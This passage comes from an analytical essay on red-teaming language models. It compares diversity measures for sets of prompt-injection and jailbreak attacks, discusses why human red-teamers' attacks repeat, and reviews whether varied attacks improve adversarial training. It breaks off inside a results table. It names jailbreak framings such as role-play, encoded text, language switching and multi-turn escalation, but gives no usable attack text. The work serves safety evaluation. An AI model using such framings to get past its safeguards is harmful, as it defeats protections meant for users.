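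Damianakis and Psounis found a similar discrepancy in real attacks. They compared a cheap version of AutoPI with PIMiner, an attacker that builds a library of strategies in advance. In samples of 98 successful attacks from each, the mean distances were 0.43 for AutoPI and 0.45 for PIMiner, a difference of 5%. The Vendi scores were 6.7 and 9.7, a difference of 45%.

The Vendi score also increases when goals and strategies vary independently. Friedman and Dieng show this with coloured shapes, and the same applies to attacks. Suppose two attacks have a similarity of 1 if they share both goal and strategy, 0.5 if they share one, and 0 if they share neither. One set contains two fake notices asking for a discount and two hard-luck stories asking for free delivery. A second set contains each of the four combinations of strategy and goal once. The mean distance between attacks is 0.67 in both sets,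 but the Vendi score is 2 in the first and about 2.8 in the second. Because every fake notice in the first set asks for a discount, a developer can't tell whether the assistant is too trusting of notices or too willing to give discounts.

Su and colleagues tested 21 embedding-based measures, including these two, on datasets whose diversity they controlled. They separated variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items are spread across them) and disparity (how different the categories are). For each property, they built sequences of five datasets in which only that property changed, and checked whether each measure ranked the datasets correctly.

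On sentences from Wikipedia, mean pairwise distance did so badly that the researchers advise against using it. Graph Entropy, which links the embeddings into a network and measures the network's structure, did best overall. Its average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the Vendi score. No measure came close to a perfect result on all three properties.

The case against mean pairwise distance is fairly strong because the arithmetic and the experiment agree, although the measure did better on variety and balance with one of the other encoders. The case for any particular replacement is weaker because none of the test sentences were attacks.

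Vendi scores are also hard to compare between papers. They can't exceed the number of attacks in the sample, so a larger sample allows a higher score. They also change with the encoder. The full version of AutoPI tied with PIMiner at 9.7 with the strategy-focused encoder, but with a general-purpose encoder, PIMiner scored 13.9 and AutoPI no more than 11.8.

Sample size also affects coverage. Across all their successes, the full version of AutoPI covered 31 of the 34 techniques and PIMiner covered 22. In samples of 98 successes, they covered an average of 22.9 and 20.4, so most of AutoPI's lead disappeared. These smaller samples included many successes from a standard attack that AutoPI tries first. On scenarios where that attack failed, AutoPI led by more, 26.0 to 20.8, with 132 successes each.

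### Estimating what is still undiscovered

All these measures describe attacks that a developer already has. A developer may also want to know whether the red-teamers are running out of ideas. The Good–Turing estimate gives a rough answer. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed it during their wartime work on the German Enigma ciphers, according to *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012). The formula is

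P(the next success uses a new strategy) ≈ N₁ / N,

where N is the number of successes so far and N₁ is the number of strategies that appear exactly once among them. If 6 strategies appear once among 50 successes, the chance that the next success will use an unseen strategy is about 6/50, or 12%.

Six of the 50 successes used a strategy that appeared only once, so a success picked at random has a 6 in 50 chance of using a strategy missing from the other 49. The estimate assumes that the 51st success is equally likely to use a strategy missing from the first 50.

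*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the bias of the estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/N. With only 50 successes, chance can still change the estimate a lot. Two more strategies that each appeared only once would have raised it from 12% to 16%. The estimate also depends on how finely the researchers divide the strategies, because narrower categories leave more strategies with only one attack.

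A more serious problem is that the method assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution, as the definition in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) makes explicit. Red-teamers violate this assumption by reusing what works, as people in the arena did repeatedly with good templates. If everyone who discovers a strategy immediately reuses it ten times, almost no strategy will appear exactly once, and the estimate will be close to zero even while people keep finding new strategies.

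Even when the assumptions hold, the 12% applies only to what the same source would find next if it carried on in the same way, not to what a different attacker would find. For example, if the 50 successes come from contractors who speak only English, they could work until the estimate reached zero and still never try an attack in Welsh.

In Damianakis and Psounis's comparison, each of the 34 techniques worked for at least one attacker, but no single attacker succeeded with all of them. AutoPI's three rivals, with up to 788 successes each, succeeded with 28 techniques between them. AutoPI succeeded with the other six, including fiction, encoded text and switching languages, but missed three that worked for the rivals.

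*Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* describes a method that estimates, for each source, how likely the next request is to produce something new. A developer could make these estimates for contractors, contest participants and automated attackers, and spend more of its budget on whichever had the highest estimate. It would still learn nothing about sources it hadn't tried.

### Where the measures go wrong

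Gibberish easily gets a high diversity score. Random strings of letters share no words, so they are maximally diverse as measured by self-BLEU. Zhao and colleagues used a classifier to keep nonsense below a set limit while training their attacker. CRT also penalized gibberish, yet some of its successful attacks were barely readable. Counting only successful attacks removes most nonsense if the judge is reliable. Zhao and colleagues found that an attacker trained purely to succeed did much worse when a second classifier judged the same attacks, so the first classifier probably misjudged some of them as successful.

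Paraphrases inflate diversity scores based on wording, and using embeddings only partly fixes this. Damianakis and Psounis warn that superficial edits can also increase embedding distances, and they use embedding scores only to check their coverage results. An attacker trained to maximise a diversity score can learn to exploit such weaknesses.

Attack length affects single-word overlap because long texts contain more common words. Two long attacks with unrelated strategies may therefore overlap more than two short ones. In the AutoPI experiments, the median length of a successful attack ranged from 31 words for AutoPI's own sweep to 219 for a rival called CtH, so comparing the two by single-word overlap would partly measure their difference in length.

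Coverage has a similar weakness, because a long attack can combine several techniques and each one counts. In the AutoPI experiments, one standard template succeeded in 98 scenarios and counted as five techniques. Its Vendi score was only 1.0, because every attack was the same text with a different goal. In another test, eight successful attacks from PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques on average, while eight from AutoPI covered 8.8. PIMiner used about five techniques per attack and AutoPI fewer than two, but AutoPI's attacks were slightly further apart by embedding distance.

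Counting failed attacks can make a set look far more diverse than its successful attacks are. Suppose a red-teamer makes 100 attempts, of which 90 are completely different from each other and fail, while the other ten are identical and succeed. The Vendi score is about 79 for all 100 attempts but 1 for the successes. *PersonaTeaming* defines its diversity score over the prompts that its attacker generates, whether or not they succeed. Zhao and colleagues calculated their main diversity scores only from successful attacks, which is the better choice when the attacks are meant for training.

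*Quality-Weighted Vendi Scores And Their Application To Diverse Experimental Design* (2024) proposes a version of the Vendi score that accounts for each item's quality. If the weighting uses only average quality, variety among failed attacks still raises the score. In the example, multiplying 79 by the 10% success rate gives about 8, although the red-teamer has found only one attack that works.

The hardest error to detect in a list of attack categories is the omission of an important one. Damianakis and Psounis frame the problem in terms of the worst case. Let R꜀ be the share of scenarios in which a model resists the best available attacks of class c. An attacker needs only one class that works, so the model is only as robust as its lowest R꜀. An evaluation that leaves out some classes takes the minimum over fewer values, so it can overestimate the model's robustness but never underestimate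 it.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios after 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one particular technique, which imitates the structure of a conversation, the model resisted in only 36%. The general attacker had been free to use that technique but evidently hadn't used it as effectively as it could have. Damianakis and Psounis also report that common benchmarks for agents contain attacks from only two to four of the six PIAtlas classes, so a red-teamer could fully cover such a benchmark without trying the other classes.

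A judge can cause a category to be missed in the same way. Zhao and colleagues first trained their attacker with a classifier that recognised a limited range of harms. When they switched to one that covered more topics, the attacker found cybersecurity attacks that had not appeared before. The earlier diversity scores had not shown that this category was missing.

### Diversity and success in OpenRT

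Wang and colleagues scored jailbreak methods for both diversity and success. Their diversity score is the mean pairwise cosine distance between successful prompts, and the success rate is the share of harmful requests for which a method got the model to comply fully. These are some of their results with GPT-5.2:

| Method | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| EvoSynth | 0.820 | 99.0% |
| X-Teaming | 0.795 | 75.5% |
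| PAIR | 0.787 | 38.5% |
| Crescendo | 0.766 | 32.5% |
| HADES | 0.604 | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 0.599 | 2.0% |
| Mousetrap | 0.174 | 97.5% |
| CipherChat | 0.055 | 14.5% |
| JOOD | below 0.001 | 65.0% |
| CS-DJ | below 0.001 | 15.0% |
| Rainbow Teaming | below 0.001 | 0.5% |

Diversity and success did not always rise together. EvoSynth did best on both, so a method doesn't have to sacrifice one for the other. Mousetrap succeeded almost as often, but its prompts were much more alike. AutoDAN's prompts were fairly varied but rarely worked. Zhao and colleagues found a trade-off when they adjusted a single attacker. As they lowered its target for success, its success rate fell from 87% to 49% and its mean distance rose slightly, from 0.378 to 0.402.

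Rainbow Teaming, a method designed specifically to search for diverse attacks, surprisingly had a diversity score of almost zero. Wang and colleagues say this is because it generated virtually identical prompts for different requests, but their success rates suggest another explanation. The rates are all multiples of 0.5%, which implies that they tested 200 requests, so Rainbow Teaming's 0.5% would be a single success. Mean pairwise distance is undefined for a single attack (the formula divides zero by zero), and a program might well record it as zero.

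This doesn't settle the matter, because HADES has a diversity score of 0.604 despite a success rate of 0.0%, and a method with no successful prompts shouldn't have a diversity score. Wang and colleagues may have calculated some of the scores from a different set of prompts, in which case Rainbow Teaming's prompts could really have been almost identical. Either way, its near-zero score is poor evidence that the method lacks diversity.

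JOOD and CS-DJ would have had about 130 and 30 successes, so a shortage of successes can't explain their scores. Both methods work through images, and a text-based measure will miss most of the variety if the image changes while the accompanying text stays the same. CipherChat may have a related problem because it puts its requests into code, and an encoder can produce similar representations for coded messages with quite different goals.

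A fairer test of Rainbow Teaming would use a model it breaks more often, such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It succeeded on 73.5% of requests to that model, or about 147 if there were 200 requests. That would be enough successful attacks to compare by meaning, goal and strategy, but Wang and colleagues published diversity scores only for GPT-5.2.

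## Why human red-teamers' attacks resemble one another

Human red-teamers send in many similar attacks. In the arena, four of the five groups of reused templates each came from a single person. People who attack image generators also repeat each other. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates from 6,105 prompts from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to make these programs produce unsafe pictures, and only 3,748 were left. The collection had about eight times as many prompts for sexual content as for hateful content.

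Whether this repetition supports OpenAI's claim about diversity depends on its cause. If people repeat themselves because they earn more that way, a developer can change the pay. But that won't help if they have run out of ideas, in which case the argument for automated attackers is stronger.

### Pay by the task

In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Anthropic collected one of the first large sets of human attacks on language models. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 people in the United States. Anthropic recruited 307 of these people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, and 17 through the freelancing site Upwork. Each worker tried to make a chatbot say something harmful in conversation and rated how well each attempt had gone. By these ratings, about 35% of the attacks succeeded.

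Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for every five conversations, so those who finished faster earned more per hour. Some saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insult aimed at a given target and beginning with a given letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, a worker could produce 520 such attacks without having to think of a new idea for any of them.

Ganguli and colleagues attribute this to the incentive to complete more tasks in less time. That is plausible, but they don't report how many attacks came from templates, or whether the Upwork workers, who earned $20 an hour regardless of how many conversations they finished, relied on templates less. About 50 people made about 80% of the attacks, so a few workers' habits could affect the whole dataset.

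Reviewers tagged each of 1,000 randomly sampled conversations with up to two of 20 topics. The five most common were discrimination, hate speech, violence, bullying, and unethical but non-violent behaviour such as lying and cheating. Child abuse, self-harm, terrorism and animal abuse were less common. This pattern may have arisen because workers chose their own topics and Anthropic encouraged them to stay within their own tolerance for upsetting material. Pay is a less likely explanation, since an attack about terrorism takes no longer to write than one about bullying.

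The fill-in templates resulted from how Anthropic organised the work. A developer could try to discourage them by paying by the hour, rejecting near-copies, or offering a bonus the first time a strategy works. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) mention a 2015 scheme that rewards people for finding weaknesses with a large impact, but add that nobody had applied it to human red-teaming of generative AI. It is reasonable to hope that better incentives would make attacks more varied, but nobody has yet measured by how much.

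### What red-teamers think they are supposed to attack

Anthropic asked workers to make the chatbot "behave badly", gave them a short list of example topics, and encouraged them to be creative. It kept the instructions open-ended so as not to limit them. The models had trained partly on computer code, yet Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to get them to write harmful programs. They suggest that experts might have tried this, or that workers might have if the instructions had mentioned it.

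Anthropic's own staff, testing the models informally, found types of attack that were missing from the public dataset. One was asking the model to play a malicious character, which requires no special knowledge and is now one of the most familiar jailbreaks. Because the staff found attacks that the 324 workers evidently missed, the gap in the dataset was not a limit on human imagination in general.

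In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and found 13 ways in which the instructions and set-up varied. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words. Some defined harm category by category, while others didn't define it at all.

They then took five sets of instructions that organisations including Anthropic, Meta and Gray Swan had written for people. A language model rewrote each set to target one of three kinds of harm (physical harm, psychological harm, and harm to people's autonomy) at one of three levels of detail, which produced 45 versions. For each version, a language model wrote 100 attacks and refined them automatically. The researchers ran these against five openly available models, making 22,500 attacks in total, of which 20,812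 gave usable results.

The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, according to another language model that acted as judge.

| Feature of the instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Risk described broadly / in moderate detail / very specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |

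The effect of more detail varied by kind of harm. As the instructions went from broad to very specific, success fell from 19.2% to 15.3% for autonomy and from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm. For psychological harm it rose from 20.7% to 22.7%, though it dipped at intermediate levels of detail.

Feffer and colleagues estimated that changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, while changing the target model shifted them by about 1.31. Starting from a success rate of 17%, these factors would raise it to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The topic mattered almost as much as the model, although neither effect was large.

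The results for examples and definitions are less secure because the researchers only compared the original sets that had these features with those that didn't. Something else about those five sets could have caused the difference.

A bigger limitation for the question of human variety is that the attackers were language models following instructions meant for people. The study also measured how often attacks succeeded, not how much they differed. Feffer and colleagues cite older psychological research in which telling people to be creative helped them come up with ideas, but the benefit depended on the other constraints they faced. Human red-teamers may not respond to examples or definitions as the language models did.

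The study also argues, independently of its experiment, that an exercise can't show that a model is free of harms nobody was looking for. If a developer asks red-teamers only for hate speech and receives only hate speech, the result doesn't show what else they could have found. Narrow instructions are a fault in how the work is organised, and an automated attacker with the same instructions would have the same blind spot.

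### Assigning each red-teamer a different target

If red-teamers cluster around a few topics when they choose for themselves, one remedy is to choose for them. Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this with STAR, a method in which a program generates a different assignment for each conversation. An assignment has up to five parts:

- a rule that the model should be made to break
- how aggressive the attack should be (low, medium or high)
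- the kind of use to imitate, such as searching for information
- a topic, which the red-teamer chooses before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, the group to target

One red-teamer testing the bakery's assistant might be assigned to get a forbidden discount through mild deception while planning a child's birthday party. The next might have to get the same discount through open pressure while complaining about a late delivery.

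The researchers used 15 target groups, made up of seven labels for race and gender and eight combinations such as "Black and female". Combining these with two rules and three levels of aggression gives 90 different assignments, before varying the use and topic. In January 2024, 227 red-teamers produced 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns. The attacks were spread fairly evenly across the target groups, as the researchers had intended.

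Weidinger and colleagues tested whether this improved coverage more generally by comparing STAR with three other sets of conversations: Anthropic's 2022 dataset, conversations from a three-day public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, and ordinary conversations in which users had flagged a bad response. They took between 3,165 and 3,976 conversations from each, sorted them all by meaning into 20 clusters, and labelled the topics by hand.

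The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts. The effective number of topics is based on entropy and would be 20 if every topic were equally common.

| Source | Most common topics | Share in the top three | Effective number of topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | Help with malicious acts, explicit fiction, crime | 52% | 10.7 |
| DEF CON, 2023 | Refusals and AI training, personal and financial data, passwords | 43% | 12.7 |
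| STAR, 2024 | Gender and race bias, racism, medical topics | 56% | 9.8 |
| Flagged by users, 2023 | Advice, software and images, refusals | 55% | 11.4 |

Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open-ended instructions don't produce broader coverage than structured ones. The data roughly support this, though the DEF CON contest, which had looser instructions, produced somewhat broader coverage than STAR. STAR's attacks focused on bias and racism because the researchers had asked for those. The assignments let the researchers control what the attacks targeted but didn't make the whole set more varied. A developer who wanted broad coverage would have to start with a broad list of rules.

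The comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the four sources also differed in models, participants and dates. The counts include failed attacks.

About 44% of the conversations that users flagged fell into two topics, general advice and a mixture of software and image analysis, which made up only about 1% of each of the three red-teaming sets. Users were reporting bad answers, not necessarily writing attacks, so some difference is expected. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that people hired to break a model look for failures in different topics from those where its users encounter them.

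Structured assignments also let researchers find failures that depend on a combination of characteristics. The model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about certain combinations of race and gender, particularly some groups of non-white women, even though it was no more likely to do so about any one race or gender. Red-teamers who chose their own targets might never have produced enough conversations about each combination to reveal this.

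Weidinger and colleagues state that the more detailed findings came at no additional cost, but they don't publish a budget. The claim is believable for the assignments, since a program can fill in five blanks for almost nothing. It is less convincing for the whole method, because two people assessed each conversation (at least 16,720 assessments in total), a third stepped in when they strongly disagreed, and the researchers had to recruit people from particular groups. The assignments can also have only so many parts, because red-teamers have to keep them all in mind, and Weidinger and colleagues stopped at five.

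### Assumptions that planners share

Before red-teamers start work, somebody decides what kinds of harm to look for and what an attack should look like. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create red-teaming datasets or use them in research. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Some had worked with experts from other fields on other projects, but none had done so for red-teaming.

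The interviewers found that these practitioners usually assessed risks for a generic person and tended to overlook who the user is, the context in which people use a model, and the type of interaction. Advice on losing weight quickly might be harmless for most adults but dangerous for a teenager with an eating disorder, and a dataset for a generic user won't distinguish between them. An attacker who works from such a dataset has no reason to try the teenager's case.

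Personal judgement also narrowed the datasets. One practitioner focused on illegal activities because fake news about celebrities seemed less serious. Another, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Both decisions are defensible, but each excluded a category of attack before anyone had tried it.

Ten of the practitioners reused existing datasets and often inherited the original categories, along with their gaps. One found that BeaverTails, which lists more than 100 harmful actions, mostly consists of rewordings of the same few. Another noticed similar repetition in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests. New attacks built from these collections will probably be repetitive in the same ways. Reuse was sometimes justified, because researchers can compare their results fairly with earlier work only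 if they use the same data.

Attackers also copy each other. One practitioner became interested in red-teaming after seeing people on Reddit share conversations in which they had got around ChatGPT's safeguards, and another studied an online community where users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. When somebody posts a trick in public, many attackers can quickly adopt it. Copying is useful because it shows which attacks real users are likely to try, but a developer that pays for each copy gets very little extra variety. Organisers can discourage copying by refusing to count attacks that are close to known ones, but they then need a measure of similarity under which a slightly reworded copy still counts as close.

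The test format also limits the attacks. Of the 22 practitioners, 19 worked only on single-turn attacks, in which the attacker sends one message and the model responds once. This excludes any strategy that begins with harmless questions and works gradually towards a forbidden one. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite a study in which some models were 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn conversation in English.

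People can sustain longer attacks when the format allows them, and STAR's conversations averaged 16 turns. Anthropic's exercise also allowed longer conversations, but most lasted between one and four turns. Extra turns make more strategies possible but don't ensure that people use them. STAR's format was also limited, since its red-teamers couldn't upload documents.

The interview sample is small. Of the 76 people invited, 22 accepted, only three of them from industry. The researchers also excluded work on security exploits, code and images, so the findings apply better to jailbreaks than to prompt injection. Within this sample, the narrow range of attacks began with the planners, and replacing the red-teamers with a program would not have widened it.

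### Language, background and expertise

Some repetition occurs because each red-teamer knows only a few languages, has lived in only a few places, and is an expert in very little. These limits will affect a red-teamer's attacks under any system of pay or instructions.

Anthropic's workers had a lot in common. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white and one as Hispanic, and nobody was under 25. Because the attack data was anonymous, Ganguli and colleagues couldn't test whether workers' backgrounds influenced their attacks. STAR recruited a more varied group, but all its participants lived in the United States and attacked the model in English.

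Several people interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues described failures that such groups would probably miss. One asked a model in English and Chinese whether prolonged phone use harms the eyes. The English answer was a sarcastic prediction of blindness, while the Chinese answer was advice not to worry and to carry on. Another reported that a model could be safe in each language separately but fail when a single sentence mixed several. A third pointed out that translation isn't enough, because a response that's ordinary in English can sound strange in Korean.

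These examples show that language can expose different failures, but not how often it does. Place names give a rough idea of how limited people's references can be. In a balanced sample of 1,000 Adversarial Nibbler prompts, Quaye and colleagues counted 58 different locations. When they had language models expand these prompts, the number rose to 535, though some increase was inevitable because the expanded set was almost 28 times as large. A new place name also doesn't necessarily make a new attack.

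Weidinger and colleagues tested whether people attack more successfully on subjects close to their own experience. Members of the targeted group made half of the attacks on that group, and outsiders made the other half. Neither insiders nor outsiders were significantly more successful. By one measure, insiders succeeded in 41% of attacks and outsiders in 35%. By another, insiders succeeded in 26% and outsiders in 29%.

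Matching made more difference when people judged the results. For hate speech, members of the targeted group said the model had broken the rule in 50% of conversations, compared with 41% for non-members. For stereotypes, the figures were 44% and 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The main text gives an overall gap of 45% to 30%, but the table gives 45% to 39%, which fits the separate results better. Group members more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or used a seemingly positive stereotype.

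The judges' background affects the variety of the training data even if it has no effect on who writes the best attacks. If outsiders miss the subtler kinds of hate speech, the developer will throw away attacks that exposed a real weakness and keep the obvious ones.

Red-teamers' lack of expertise can distort the data in a similar way. Some of Anthropic's red-teamers asked for instructions on making weapons or drugs, and Ganguli and colleagues weren't sure they knew enough to tell whether the answers were accurate, so a fluent but useless answer could have counted as a successful attack. A practitioner interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues made the same point about poison gas and thought red-teaming should involve more people from outside computer science.

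The obvious response is to recruit more widely. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, published on 27 July 2026, introduces the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft argues that many of the most serious failures require specialist knowledge, several languages or regional understanding that no internal team has on its own. It has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists to take part in red-teaming directly.

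In *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*, Pistorius (2026) reports a $25,000 gift to the University of Washington, and NYU (2026) reports the same amount for its own research group. If all 18 laboratories received this much, the total would be $450,000, more than ten times the arena's prize pool. But the gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories don't have to produce attacks for Microsoft. They may produce new methods, studies of local risks, or research on how AI can help defenders.

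Microsoft has announced no results from the alliance, such as how many new strategies its members have found or which languages they have covered. The specialist network is closer to a remedy for repetitive attacks, but it is still being built. The alliance is evidence that a large developer considers its internal red team too narrow, but the benefit of widening it is still unproven.

Wider recruitment also makes the shortage of attacks worse. Even in the United States, Weidinger and colleagues couldn't find as many non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men as they wanted. A developer that needs a toxicologist who speaks Tamil will have far fewer candidates and will have to pay them more than workers on Mechanical Turk. People may well be able to supply varied attacks, but those who would add the most variety are unlikely to write thousands of attacks each.

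### Getting stuck, and ideas that nobody listed

A little evidence suggests that people also fail to think of new attacks when they have all the knowledge they need. In a small study in *PersonaTeaming*, participants invented fictional users, and a tool rewrote attacks from those users' points of view. All of the participants were surprised by the rewritten attacks and said they would not have thought of those directions, although they had invented the users themselves. They then developed the suggestions into successful attacks.

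This looks like a general human limit that better pay wouldn't obviously remove. It was also fairly easy to overcome. The participants needed a push in a new direction, but could then continue on their own.

The case for human red-teamers is that they can think of harms nobody has listed. A program can easily produce a thousand combinations of harms and strategies, but only from a list that somebody has written. The workers in Ganguli and colleagues' study thought of harms that were not on the researchers' list. When reviewers sorted the attacks by topic, "Other" was one of their common choices, although they had 19 more specific labels.

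Quaye and colleagues identified seven attack strategies from Adversarial Nibbler participants' descriptions of how their attacks worked. One was to ask for an innocent object that looks like a forbidden one. Another was to ask the model to leave something out, which caused the model to include it because models overlook negative words. The researchers then gave the list of strategies to language models as a guide for writing more attacks.

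Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, looked for a bias in language models that most lists of harms would leave out. In South Korea, many people regard graduates of universities outside the Seoul area as less able, and employers may rate them lower for identical work. Because admission appears to depend on merit, outsiders can easily mistake this prejudice for a fair assessment. The researchers asked 20 people who had experienced it to elicit the same bias from language models, and the participants based their strategies on their own experiences of discrimination.

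All 20 belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study can't show that outsiders would have done worse. Insiders had no significant advantage in STAR, which gives some reason to doubt it. However, STAR assigned every red-teamer a group to target, so it tested whether insiders are better at carrying out an attack, not at thinking of one. A red-teamer from another country could perhaps have exposed the Korean stereotype just as effectively after hearing about it, but would probably never have thought to try.

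Participants reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, along with a stronger sense of agency from helping to protect others. Sessions lasted two to two and a half hours, and the researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed signs of trauma. Few developers could ask such people for thousands of attacks, but they wouldn't have to, because once one person points out a harm, a developer can add it to everyone else's assignments.

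## Whether more varied attacks make a trained model more robust

Repetitive attacks are a problem for training only if varied ones would protect the model better. In its claim, OpenAI takes for granted that they would. But with a fixed number of attacks, covering more strategies means having fewer examples of each.

### Breadth against depth

With a fixed number of attacks, covering more strategies leaves fewer examples of each. Suppose a developer has 1,000 successful attacks, and a model learns to resist a strategy after training on 50 examples of it (an invented threshold). If all 1,000 attacks use the same strategy, the model learns to resist only that one, and the other 950 examples are wasted. If the attacks are spread evenly over 20 strategies, the model gets 50 examples of each and learns to resist all 20. If they are spread evenly over 40, it gets only 25 examples of each and learns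 to resist none.

In general, with N attacks spread evenly over s strategies and a threshold of m examples,

strategies learned = s if N/s ≥ m, and 0 otherwise.

The best number of strategies is therefore N/m. With 2,000 attacks, that number would be 40 instead of 20, so a developer that wants to cover more strategies needs more attacks.

Real models don't learn at a sharp threshold, and strategies overlap. Suppose the 40 strategies form 20 pairs, and every example of one strategy also counts as an example of its partner. The 1,000 attacks would then be enough for all 40, and the developer could leave out one strategy from each pair and get the same result. The variety a training set needs depends on how far resistance to one strategy carries over to others, which only experiments can show.

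### Changing only the source of the attacks

Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *CHASE*. They used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that rewrites harmful requests, without showing it any existing jailbreaks. The attacker's reward was the product of two scores, one for getting past the target's refusals and one for getting an answer to the original request. They then trained the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about 800 rewrites that had succeeded against it and about 800 plain harmful requests. A final stage added ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

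They repeated the training with attacks from PAIR to find out whether the source of the attacks mattered. In PAIR, a language model keeps revising an attack in response to the target's replies. They then tested both defenders with PAIR and four other methods. TAP explores several lines of revision at once, AutoDAN evolves attacks through repeated mutation, and PAP uses persuasion techniques. The fourth method translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic.

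The researchers scored each response with StrongREJECT, which is

(1 − r)(c + s − 2) / 8,

where r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and c and s rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific the answer is. A refusal scores 0 and a detailed harmful answer scores up to 1. These are the scores averaged over two sets of 100 harmful requests:

| Attack used in the test | Before training | Trained on PAIR attacks | Trained on CHASE attacks |
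|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Mean | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Training on CHASE attacks reduced the mean score by 43.2%, and training on PAIR attacks reduced it by 28.6%. Most of the reduction for the PAIR-trained defender came from the PAIR test, which resembled its training data. Without that test, the reductions are 50.6% for CHASE and 8.9% for PAIR.

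The score can fall even when just as many attacks succeed. When PAIR attacked the CHASE-trained defender with one of the two sets of requests, the defender refused 11% of the time, the same rate as before training. The score still fell by 20% because the defender's harmful answers became less convincing and less specific. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50, so some of the apparent robustness may be a decline in the quality of its answers.

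Markasserithodi and colleagues write that the gap between the defenders was widest on the attacks least like PAIR, namely AutoDAN, TAP and PAP. Including TAP is odd, because elsewhere they group it with PAIR as a method that refines prompts in response to the target's replies. Yet training on PAIR attacks lowered the TAP score by only 11%. Similar search methods may produce quite different texts, or the defender may have learned something specific to the PAIR attacks in its training set.

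The experiment shows that the source of attacks can matter a great deal, but it doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because the researchers didn't measure how diverse either training set was. They suggest that their attacker discovered framings, such as fiction and role-play, that many other methods also use. If so, the advantage would come from overlap with the test attacks, which a fairly narrow training set could also have. When most attacks use a few framings, training heavily on those could stop more attacks than training lightly on many.

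The two sets may also have differed in quality. All the CHASE rewrites had succeeded against the model that was then trained on them, and CHASE's successful attacks produced more convincing and specific harmful answers than PAIR's. But training on the PAIR attacks cut the score on PAIR itself by 79%, so they can't have been useless, even though little of that improvement carried over to other kinds of attack.

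### Training on one attacker's attacks and testing with another's

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, came closer to varying diversity on its own. They compared two automated attackers that succeed about equally often but differ greatly in variety. Both are GFlowNets, which learn to produce each attack y with a probability proportional to its reward R(y):

π(y) = R(y) / Z,

where Z is the total reward of all possible attacks. An attacker that only maximises its reward can keep repeating its best attack, whereas a GFlowNet should produce two equally good attacks equally often. Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible attacks, so the earlier GFlowNet attacker learned an estimate of Z, which made training unstable. The new version, S-GFN, compares attacks in pairs. Z cancels, leaving the condition

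log(π(y₁) / π(y₂)) = log(R(y₁) / R(y₂)).

S-GFN also ignores pairs whose rewards are nearly equal, since the difference may be noise, and gives no reward for gibberish.

For the cross-attack test, the researchers collected attacks from one method, paired each with a standard refusal, and fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on these pairs. They then attacked the fine-tuned model with every method. Each method generated 1,024 prompts, and a prompt counted as successful if a classifier gave the model's responses an average toxicity score above 0.5. To count distinct attacks, they grouped successful prompts with similar meanings.

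The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded, averaged over three trials. GFN is the earlier GFlowNet attacker.

| Attacker | Distinct attacks on the original model | Original model | Trained on GFN | Trained on Jailbreak-R1 | Trained on Rainbow Teaming | Trained on S-GFN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFN | 18 | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
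| Rainbow Teaming | 33 | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| S-GFN | 134 | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

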